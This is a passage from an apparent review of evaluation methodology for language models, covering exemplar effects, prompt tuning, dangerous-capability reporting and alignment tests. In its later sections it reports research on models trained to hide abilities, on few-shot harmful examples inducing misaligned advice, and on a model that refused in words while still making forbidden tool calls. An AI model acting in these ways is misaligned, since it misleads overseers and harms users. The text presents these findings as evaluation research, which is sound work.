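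If an evaluator uses fresh exemplars for each item without recording which ones the item followed, nobody can later estimate how much the exemplars mattered. The published score looks just like one from an ordinary run, so a reader can't tell whether the model is stable across exemplars or whether large effects happened to cancel out.

Keeping a record solves only part of this problem. If every item has a unique set of exemplars, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the set from the difficulty of the item. Drawing from a list of 40 sets would help, but on a 500-item test each set would cover only 12 or 13 items. For a model that scores 80%, the estimated variance between sets would have a standard error of about 30 squared percentage points, while the true variance in the example is 4. Knowing from other runs how hard each item is for the model would reduce this error, but not enough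 to make the estimate useful.

An evaluator who wants both a precise score and an estimate of the exemplar effect can combine the two designs. In a pilot, they run a few models on the same items with, say, eight exemplar sets and estimate the variance components. They then use fresh exemplars for every item in the main evaluation.

### Estimating many prompts from a few runs

An average over prompts doesn't show how badly a model does with an unlucky prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores over a list of prompt templates without running most combinations of template and test item. The median is a typical score. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might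 get.

PromptEval uses the item response equation from the previous section, with the discrimination of every item set to 1. It applies to one language model at a time, so the templates take the place of the test-takers. θ now measures how well a template works for this model, and *b* still measures how hard an item is. The evaluator runs a small sample of the template-item combinations, chosen so that every template and every item appears about equally often. The evaluator then fits the equation to these answers to estimate θ and *b*, and uses the estimates to predict the chance of success for every skipped combination. Each template's estimated score combines its observed answers with the predictions for the remaining items.

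On MMLU, PromptEval gave accurate estimates for 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. An MMLU subject has about 246 questions on average, so this is 492 answers, or about five per template. At 80% accuracy, a plain average of five answers would have a standard error of 18 percentage points. PromptEval does better because it uses answers from all templates to estimate each item's difficulty. The more advanced versions also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation or a numerical summary of their wording, so that answers from one template improve the estimates for similar ones. Estimating extreme percentiles takes more answers than estimating the median, and the advantage over plain averages was smaller with only 20 templates.

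Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on all 100 templates to check their estimates. The best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points within a single subject, but the differences were fairly small over all 57 subjects. A 10-point range implies a standard deviation of only about 2 points, because the best and worst of 100 random draws from a normal distribution are about five standard deviations apart. In a subject with 246 questions, this much variation could arise if the answers to about 40% of them flipped independently between right and wrong. Which templates worked best also varied widely between models, so a template's effect seems to be mostly specific to the model.

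The conditions in these experiments are templates, which differ in wording and layout. PromptEval doesn't treat exemplars as a separate source of variation. An evaluator could replace the templates with exemplar sets and use features such as the last exemplar's label or the number of positive exemplars. But in the equation, a good condition helps on every item, whereas a label bias makes some items easier and others harder. These two effects largely cancel in θ, so predictions for individual items would be wrong even if the total were about right. Adding an interaction between the set's last label and the item's correct label would probably fix this problem.

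### The mixed models of NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a more general tool, the generalized linear mixed model. This is a regression for outcomes such as right or wrong answers. It can treat some effects as fixed, such as the abilities of the models under test, and others as random draws from a larger population, such as the difficulties of the items.

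Evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the benchmark questions are only a sample of them. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

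Keller and colleagues tested the approach with 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but the questions differed more from one another. This matters for planning an evaluation, because repeated runs reduce the error from inconsistency, but reducing the error from sampling questions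 requires new questions.

That split has no separate term for the effect of exemplars. If every run uses the same exemplar set, its effect becomes part of the model's estimated ability. If the set changes between runs, its effect is counted as inconsistency on the same question, along with the randomness of the model's output. The narrower intervals leave out the error from choosing one exemplar set over another, so a reader could trust them too much.

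Nothing in the method prevents an evaluator from adding exemplars. With θ for ability and *b* for difficulty, as before, the extended version is

$$\log\frac{P_{mje}}{1-P_{mje}}=\theta_m-b_j+c_e+d_{me},\qquad c_e\sim N(0,\sigma_c^2),\quad d_{me}\sim N(0,\sigma_d^2)$$

The term *c* is the effect of the exemplar set on all models, and *d* is its additional effect on one model. They correspond to the exemplar and model-by-exemplar components in the worked design, but on the log-odds scale. Changing the scale can affect the result. When Messing refitted the MMLU data on the log-odds scale, the share of variance from prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. This scale suits right-or-wrong answers better, especially when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. An evaluator who needs the error in percentage points has to convert the results back, and should do so at the accuracy of the model being evaluated.

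## Dangerous-capability evaluations

Developers often compare a model's dangerous-capability score with a fixed reference, such as the average score of human experts. A change of examples that shifts every model's score therefore matters as much as one that shifts a single model's score. Developers rarely publish the data needed to measure these shifts.

### Exemplars in published safety reports

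Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, on four tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of practical biology. The prompts for three tasks (laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and molecular cloning) contained ten examples, while those for the fourth, reading figures, contained none. Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance on all four. Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on the three tasks with examples but not on reading figures, where it scored 69%.

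Anthropic reports one score per task, under one exemplar condition. The ten exemplars may have lowered the scores, because Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before answering and exemplars often hurt models that do. Higher scores on those three tasks wouldn't change the conclusion, since they would still be above the baseline. But only the figure task kept the model below the threshold, and a run with exemplars might have shown whether that result depended on the prompt. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied the corresponding safeguards anyway.

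Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) comes closer to a test of invariance, although it varied the system prompt (standing instructions given before the question) rather than the exemplars. Meta gave its 32-billion-parameter coding model four multiple-choice biology tests under six conditions, including no system prompt, an instruction to work step by step, and a long description of a panel of experts. On VCT, the virology test that Anthropic also uses, scores ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%. Human experts average 22%, so the model scored below them under three conditions and above them under the other three. The same happened on a test about human pathogens, where scores ranged from 28.9% to 34.0% and experts scored 31%.

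These differences may be pure chance. Meta used 101 VCT questions, and its rule for repeated runs implies that it asked each one seven times. The six scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and random variation in about 700 answers could produce one of up to 1.6. The choice of prompt also didn't affect Meta's decision, which rested on a comparison with other open models, the best of which scored 40.7% on VCT.

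| Model and test | Exemplars in the prompt | Other conditions with published results |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, three LAB-Bench tasks | 10 | None |
| Opus 4.5, LAB-Bench figures | 0 | None with exemplars |
| Code World Model, four biology tests | None described | Six system prompts |
| Mythos 5.1, VCT | None described | None for this model; two software versions for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, RNA design with earlier attempts | Eight graded reports | The task without the reports |

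Readers often can't tell which prompt a test used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports fully described the elicitation for any test.

None of the system cards and reports in the table gives results for a second set of exemplars or a test of invariance across sets. Any estimate of how much exemplars change dangerous-capability scores is therefore an inference from ordinary benchmarks. That inference is reasonable for multiple-choice science questions, which resemble MMLU-Pro, but weak for long tasks that use tools.

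### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, the best a person can do when trying hard, from typical performance, what the person usually does. A mathematics exam is meant to measure the first and a personality questionnaire the second. Tests of invariance don't measure exactly either one, because the average over interchangeable conditions describes how a model does with an ordinary prompt.

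A safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough to release, often depends on the most the model can do, because someone who wants help with a weapon will try other exemplars if the first ones work badly. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to 20 times would have. It also points out that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. This means a reported maximum is incomplete unless the evaluator states which users could reach it and with how much effort.

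The choice between measuring typical and maximum performance can greatly change a score. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it counts as solving the task 89% of the time. Meta chose this rule because real attackers can also try repeatedly.

If evaluators tune the prompt for each model, the models no longer take the test under the same conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats scoring separately from prompts and settings. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and the same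 graders. It recommends keeping prompts and settings constant if the aim is to compare how models respond to a particular prompt. But if the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that doesn't suit the model reveals little.

A few-shot evaluation may need two scores. A developer can run a new model and its predecessor with the same exemplar sets to check whether the new one is better, but should look for exemplars that suit the new model when checking whether it is below a danger threshold.

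### Tuning without fooling oneself

Tuning prompts creates a new source of error, because if an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. According to the guide, adjusting prompts on the same items that produce the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap.

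| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Reading outputs by hand and trying things out |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of the items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30% of the items | One final run, after tuning has ended |

The evaluator should record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded. Exemplars need care that the guide doesn't spell out. Because they are solved questions, they have to come from outside the evaluation set, and a near-copy of an evaluation item would leak its answer.

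METR (2024), a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure, such as an answer that the parser missed, is one that wouldn't stop a real user. The evaluator may fix it, even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as a wrong calculation, reflects what the model can't do. The evaluator should try hard to overcome real failures on the development items, but must leave any that remain in the final test.

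Developers are sometimes less strict. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic refined its prompts by studying failures and reported the highest score across several versions of the model. Meta seems to have compared its six system prompts on the same questions it used for the final scores. The resulting bias is probably small, because there were only six prompts and the differences were small. It also makes the model look more dangerous, which is a safer error than making it look less dangerous.

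Even a careful search over prompts may not find a model's best performance. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability. Prompting revealed the ability in multiple-choice tests, but in a programming task only further training did. A tuned few-shot score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and its actual ability may be much higher.

### What tuning does to gaps and rankings

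Two studies have tuned prompts separately for each model on ordinary benchmarks. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on seven benchmarks of general and medical knowledge. It started from the fixed prompts of HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, which contained no examples. It then tried a step-by-step prompt and two automatic optimizers. Both optimizers searched for up to three good examples to include, and one also rewrote the instructions. Neither had access to the test items.

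Tuning raised scores by about four points on average and changed the ranking on three of the seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | Fixed prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | 76.3 and 77.1 | 80.6 and 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 and 84.0 | 90.7 and 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench, medical calculations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | 21.0 and 34.0 | 35.3 and 34.7 |

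Each score has a 95% interval of about two to three points on either side, so only GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is clear. On MedCalc-Bench, the disappearance of a 13-point gap matters much more than the change of order. Tuning can also widen gaps, as on GPQA, where o3-mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

Adding exemplars barely changed average accuracy. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 64.9% with a plain prompt, 68.5% when the prompt asked for reasoning and 68.6% when the optimizers also added exemplars. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught up with o3-mini mainly because o3-mini reasoned before answering under every prompt, while Claude did so only when the prompt told it to. This is some evidence that exemplars matter less once a model reasons, although they raised some scores and lowered others. Compared with reasoning alone, the first optimizer's exemplars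 raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered it by 3.2 points on GPQA.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes. They ranked five unnamed models from 2024 twice, once with randomly chosen exemplars and once with exemplars and instructions that an optimizer had picked for each model. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. It was −0.11 on GSM8K, 0.40 on OpenbookQA and 0.80 on MMLU.

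On GSM8K, one model fell from joint first place to last. Its accuracy was 92.7% with random exemplars and 82.3% with the optimized prompt, a drop of nearly four standard errors on 300 problems. Optimizing a prompt can therefore lower a model's score, so an evaluator looking for the maximum should also test untuned prompts. The OpenbookQA and MMLU results are weaker evidence. Most OpenbookQA scores were between 93% and 98%, so small differences decide how the models rank. The published MMLU scores for the tuned and few-shot prompts are identical to the GSM8K ones for all five models, which must be a copying error, so nobody can check the 0.80 reported for MMLU.

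Some of the gains came from the scoring rule. Sadjoli and colleagues took the last whole number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem, and Cheng and colleagues had found that this kind of rule misreads correct answers. For one model, the optimizer added an instruction to put the final answer at the end. That model's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, but unoptimized random exemplars alone raised it to 92.0%. The failures that these prompts eliminated were largely what METR calls spurious, and a better parser would probably have fixed many of them for every model.

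Neither study used a dangerous-capability test or repeated its optimization to see how much the result varies. But they do show that how models rank under one fixed prompt can be a poor guide to how they rank in capability.

### A score of 45% and a mark of 50%

Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it can score 50% on a test, and the model gets 45% of 500 items right with one exemplar set. Suppose also that its score has a standard deviation of three points across exemplar sets, the middle of the two-to-four-point range that Li, Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

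The developer wants to know how high the model's true average could plausibly be, and so calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound. With *n* exemplar sets and scores in percentage points, it is

$$45+1.645\sqrt{\frac{45\times 55}{500}+\frac{3^2}{n}}$$

The first term under the root is the error from sampling items, and the second is the error from sampling exemplar sets. Most published intervals leave out the second.

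| Errors the developer allows for | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | 2.2 points | 48.7% |
| Items and a single exemplar set | 3.7 points | 51.1% |
| Items and ten exemplar sets that average 45% | 2.4 points | 49.0% |

With the usual interval, the developer would conclude that the model is below the threshold. The same data do not support that conclusion if the interval also accounts for variation across exemplar sets. With nine more exemplar sets, the data would support it again if the average stayed at 45%. Adding questions would not be enough, because the upper bound would still be 50.1% with 5,000 questions and one exemplar set.

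The calculation treats the three points as known, but a developer with only one run cannot estimate them and would have to borrow a figure from another model or test. The calculation is also slightly too cautious, because part of the variation between sets comes from individual answers that flip independently, which the item error already covers.

The 49.0% bound applies to the average exemplar set, but a determined user would look for a better one. If scores across sets follow a normal distribution, the best of ten should score about 49.6%, which is 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, above the average. The chance that at least one of the ten reaches 50% is 39%, even though the average is five points lower. A developer who reports the average and one who reports the best set could therefore reach different decisions about the same model.

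### Capability or luck

The extra 4.6 points can have two causes. The winning exemplars may demonstrate a useful method, in which case a malicious user could also use them to get better answers from the model. Or they may, by chance, have made several borderline answers correct on these items.

Items that played no part in the choice can separate the two explanations. The evaluator picks the best set on the tuning items and then runs it, along with several of the others, on the evaluation items. If the winner is still 4.6 points ahead, the advantage is real. If it falls back to the average of the others, it was luck. Usually it will land somewhere in between. The expected lead on new items is

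$$4.6\times\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_u^2/I}$$

The variance of *s* is the part of the exemplar effect that all items share, the variance of *u* is the part specific to each item, and *I* is the number of tuning items. In the example, the denominator is 9. At a score of 45% on 500 items, independent flips can account for at most 4.95 of that, so at least 45% of the variance must be shared. The winner should then keep at least 2.1 points of its 4.6-point lead and score between 47.1% and 49.6% on new items. With only 100 tuning items, independent flips alone could produce a standard deviation of five points, and the winner's whole lead might be luck.

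Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they searched for good ways to order the examples in the prompt. The orders they chose kept a larger advantage on newspaper articles than on GSM8K.

Held-out items are scarce. If the developer with 500 items followed the suggested split, only 100 to 150 would be left for the final run. A score of 45% on that many items would have a standard error of four to five points, about as large as the effect in question, and an upper bound of 51.7 to 53.2% before any allowance for exemplars. According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute sizes matter more. For a test near a danger mark, it would make sense to tune on fewer items and keep more for the final run. But a search on few items is more likely to pick a mediocre exemplar set, so the final score may understate what the model can do.

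Trying more exemplar sets also tends to raise the best score found. If scores across sets have a standard deviation of three points, the best of 100 sets should be about 7.5 points above the average, compared with 4.6 for the best of ten. Two laboratories with equally capable models could therefore report scores almost three points apart because one tried more sets. When each model has its own exemplars, a fair comparison requires the same number of candidate sets, the same tuning items and the same budget for every model.

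### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test score close to its lowest or highest possible value can barely move, so a stable score at either end is weak evidence of invariance. Very easy items have the same problem.

Meta tested four models on ten practice machines from a hacking-training platform, and none of the models fully broke into any of them. This is a clear floor effect, because a different prompt could have made a model considerably better without raising its score above zero. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, and that percentage could reflect a change of prompt.

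In multiple-choice tests, guessing raises the floor. WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, has four options per question. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

$$0.25+0.75k$$

The formula also shrinks exemplar effects, because an exemplar set that raises *k* by four points raises the score by only three. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier scored 66% on the chemistry questions, which corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers. Even 55% overstates what the model could produce unaided, since recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. As an example, Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome.

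Changing the answer format can move a test away from its ceiling. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT in which they had to pick one correct answer. Reed and colleagues recount that the test was later changed to require models to identify every correct statement, and o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden this nine-point difference, and it could hide an exemplar effect in the same way.

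Ceiling effects are now the more common problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge had become saturated, though VCT was an exception. Even on VCT, Anthropic's best models now score so far above the experts that no plausible change of exemplars would bring them below the experts' score. The exact error matters most for weaker models, such as small open ones, and for new tests that are still hard.

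### When the two errors cost different amounts

A high score supports a stronger conclusion than a low one. If a model exceeds a danger threshold with any fair prompt, it has the ability the test measures, unless the score is due to chance or leaked answers. If it falls short with one prompt, it might still pass with another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges that it tested models with little elicitation, but most of them still exceeded its threshold for hazardous biological knowledge. Better prompts could only have strengthened that finding, but the results for the models that stayed below the threshold remain in doubt.

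The consequences differ as well. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe can't take the release back if the weights are open. One that wrongly concludes a model is dangerous spends money on safeguards and denies some legitimate researchers a useful tool. Let *p* be the probability that the model is really above the mark. Treating it as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

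where the two costs are those of a false alarm and of a missed danger. If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the limit is 5%, which is the standard that a one-sided 95% bound applies. In the example with a mark of 50%, and with no other evidence about the model, *p* is 9.0% after one exemplar set and 1.9% after ten. The developer should treat the model as dangerous in the first case but not in the second. If a miss is 99 times as costly, the limit is 1%, and even ten sets aren't enough.

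This reasoning doesn't justify reporting the highest score from an unlimited search. With enough candidate prompts and no held-out items, almost any model would pass, so passing would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. It is better to estimate the score without bias and be cautious when deciding how to act on it. Anthropic does something close to this with Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.81 on one long virology task, where the mark for notable capability is 0.80, and a different prompt might have put it below the mark. Anthropic applies its safeguards against help with known weapons, though it admits that it is hard to be sure whether the model needs them. It also restricts the model's help with some dual-use biology research, although Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons.

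## Alignment evaluations

Examples in a mathematics test show a model how to answer, but those in an alignment evaluation also show it how to behave. Suppose a tester measures how often a model gives reckless advice and puts eight example questions with answers before each test question. If the example answers tell people to borrow money and bet it on shares, the model may give similar advice, and the score will then mostly reflect the prompt. If the example answers are all prudent, they may hide a tendency to give reckless advice that would appear in ordinary use.

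Alignment evaluations aim to measure how often a model misbehaves in the contexts that matter, and misbehavior with one prompt shows only that it can misbehave. Searching for the most effective exemplars, as an evaluator might when a model is near a danger threshold, would make the model's usual conduct look worse than it is.

### Exemplars that induce misalignment

Emergent misalignment happens when a model picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour and also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small dataset). *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Afonin and others with showing that examples in a prompt can cause it without fine-tuning. Afonin and others explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to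 put the context first made the effect stronger.

Few-shot prompts with harmful answers both expose the model to harmful text and cue it to write the next answer in the series. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of bad advice in two forms. In one, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question and a blank for the answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from reference documents.

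They then asked 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers and counted as misaligned any that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The table gives the share of misaligned answers over ten sets of eight examples.

| Subject of the bad advice | Shown as exemplars | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

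A related run with no examples in the prompt produced no misaligned answers out of 256. The effect hardly shrank on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when given the examples, the model told someone who felt isolated abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. People who labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found nearly the same rates as the judge.

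Further controls, mostly with a single set of financial advice, suggest that the effect depends on inviting the model to continue the examples. The question-and-answer layout produced almost no misaligned answers when a label called the pairs negative examples (0%) or case reports (0.8%). Documents had no effect unless the prompt asked the model to imitate them, in which case 68.0% of the answers were misaligned. The same request did not cause misalignment when the documents contained sensible advice of the same length.

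That last control doesn't show whether sensible exemplars can hide a bad tendency, because Gemini gave almost no misaligned answers even without exemplars. Testing this would require a model that misbehaves fairly often without them.

The choice of exemplars also seems to matter. Across the ten financial sets, the gap between exemplars and documents ranged from 11 to 41 points. With 64 answers per set and a rate near 30%, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of ten sets about 18 points apart. The observed range of 30 points is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of roughly eight points. This variation is well above the effect of swapping exemplars on most ordinary benchmarks. The 24-point range for sports could be due to chance.

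With one series of financial examples, Gemini's misalignment rate was about 40% when the prompt contained two, four or eight of them, but it fell to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64 as the model refused more often. A tester who tried only the longest prompt would have thought Gemini fairly resistant. Liu and colleagues caution that the longer prompts also contained different examples, so the number of examples may not have caused the drop.

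Most other models showed little or no effect. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial exemplars. Kimi K2.5 did so 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% after documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in 32 attempts each, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Open models with up to 72 billion parameters mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 64 or 128 exemplars.

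These results show how exemplars can create a difference between models. Gemini and GPT-5.5 both scored about zero when the bad advice came as documents, but Gemini looked far worse when it came as exemplars. The identification problem, whether the prompt changed the test or the model being tested, has a fairly clear answer here because the model's conduct did change. As with wrong labels, the meaning of the score depends on the trait the tester intended to measure. Harmful exemplars invalidate a measurement of default behaviour, but they belong in a test of how easily bad examples lead a model to misbehave, and on that test Gemini's higher rate is a real weakness.

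A system message can cancel the effect of the examples. Liu and colleagues also tried prompts that openly told Gemini to continue the bad pattern, and 40 to 56% of its answers were misaligned. When they added a system message describing the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers to each prompt was misaligned. Two laboratories using identical examples could therefore get very different results if only one included a cautious system message.

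Exemplars might also affect behaviour indirectly. A row of solved questions is common in tests and rare in ordinary conversation, so it could lead a model to treat the prompt as a test and behave better than usual. Liu and colleagues didn't record whether the models treated the prompts as tests, so their results neither confirm nor refute this hypothesis. An experiment to test it would present the same exemplars once as a numbered test and once as a natural conversation, and would measure both whether the model treats the prompt as a test and how it behaves.

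### Bias scores, opinions and actions

Much of the other evidence on the stability of alignment scores comes from changing the wording and layout of prompts. It can show how easily the scores change, but not how much they would change with different examples in the prompt.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on two fairness benchmarks. One, BBQ, scores social bias from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased. They presented the answer options in 11 layouts and had the model give either its answer or its reasons first, which made 22 versions of the prompt. They ran each version five times.

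For a typical model and category of bias, the version of the prompt accounted for 55 to 61% of the variance in BBQ scores and 85 to 90% on the other benchmark. Even if the version had no effect, 22 groups of five runs would produce a share of about 19% by chance. Correcting for this lowers the BBQ figures to about 44 and 52%. The shares compare the effect of the prompt only with random variation between runs, so they don't show that the prompt matters more than the model. The rankings are better evidence on that point, because models often moved from one end to the other in the categories that Tang and colleagues plotted.

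They also report that some bias scores changed sign, and give detailed figures for one open model, GLM 4.7 Flash. Its score for bias about physical appearance was 0.122 with one version of the prompt and −0.002 with another. The second score is practically zero, so the model did not switch to the opposite bias. Other sign changes in the same results also pair a clear bias with a score within 0.005 of zero. This is still a serious problem for the test, because laboratories using different versions of the prompt would disagree about whether the model is biased.

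Questions without a correct answer may be especially sensitive to changes in the prompt. Knowledge of the capital of Italy should keep a model's answer the same however the tester lays out the options, but nothing similar fixes its answer on whether taxes are too high. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of questions about politics and values. They tested four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) but don't give the exact sizes. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer.

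| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average, including two other changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order may overstate how inconsistent the answers to opinion questions are. The paper describes tracking the correct option through each reshuffle, but opinion questions have no correct option, so the analysis may not have matched some answers to the options' new positions. Without the option-order row, the average gap between opinion and factual questions falls from 6.2 points to 4.6. Answers to opinion questions would still be less stable, but only modestly, and synonyms would hardly affect either kind.

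The acceptable amount of instability depends on the size of the difference a test is meant to detect. Schwager and colleagues measured both on one scale. They gave each of their 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) five personas, which are short descriptions of a person to imitate. Answers to a personality questionnaire should differ between personas but not between equivalent prompts. To produce equivalent prompts, the researchers used five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question and the option symbols, most of them taken or adapted from published research. Combining these versions gave 625 prompts for every question and persona.

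Two equivalent prompts typically shifted the answers by half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. The study then calculated an artifact share,

$$\text{artifact share}=\frac{\text{variation explained by the four equivalent changes}}{\text{variation explained by those changes and the persona}}$$

This share was above 50% for many questions, even in the 14-billion-parameter models, though the personas influenced larger models more than the smallest ones.

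A share above 50% may be less serious than it sounds, because it adds up four sources of error and compares them with one source of signal. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each source of error explained 6%, the persona would be by far the largest component, but the artifact share would be 24/44, or about 55%. The share also depends on the personas, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may contain too little about personality to produce distinct answers. Reading the answers from option probabilities may also have inflated the share.

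A model's actions may also differ from its written responses. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks in Korean, each phrased in six ways, such as politely, urgently or with an appeal to authority. Kim detected no unsafe responses when the models could only write, but they sometimes broke the safety rules when they also had tools. In one example, the model refused in words but still made the forbidden tool calls.

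| Model | Neutral request | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 15.4% |

Qwen3-8B would have appeared perfectly safe in a neutral test. But the cause of the difference between urgent and neutral requests is uncertain, because the models' information about their environment included a label naming the type of request, and they may have reacted to the label as well as the wording. In a follow-up with neutral requests of similar length and no instruction to skip checks, urgent requests still led to more violations in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

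Kim also found that different phrasings exposed different failures. In the follow-up, the phrasing that caused the most violations in Qwen3-32B exposed failures on 12 of the 52 tasks, and all four phrasings together exposed failures on 21. Some of that increase would have come from running the tests four times as often, even with the same phrasing. Kim leaves a comparison with equal numbers of runs to future work.

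### What personality tests can and cannot show

Researchers have tested invariance between people and models most often with personality questionnaires. These usually measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. They modelled each answer as

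$$x = m + k(\theta-m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *m* is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, and *b* is response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the question. The keying *k* is 1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool".

Suppose a worried person answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 1, so the person's estimated neuroticism is one point above the middle of the scale. A model that answers 4 to both items has a difference of zero, so its estimated neuroticism is at the middle of the scale and its response bias is 1.

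Answers to ordinary and reversed items had strong negative correlations among people (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should if the trait drives the answers. The correlations were positive among models (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. The bias was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary models.

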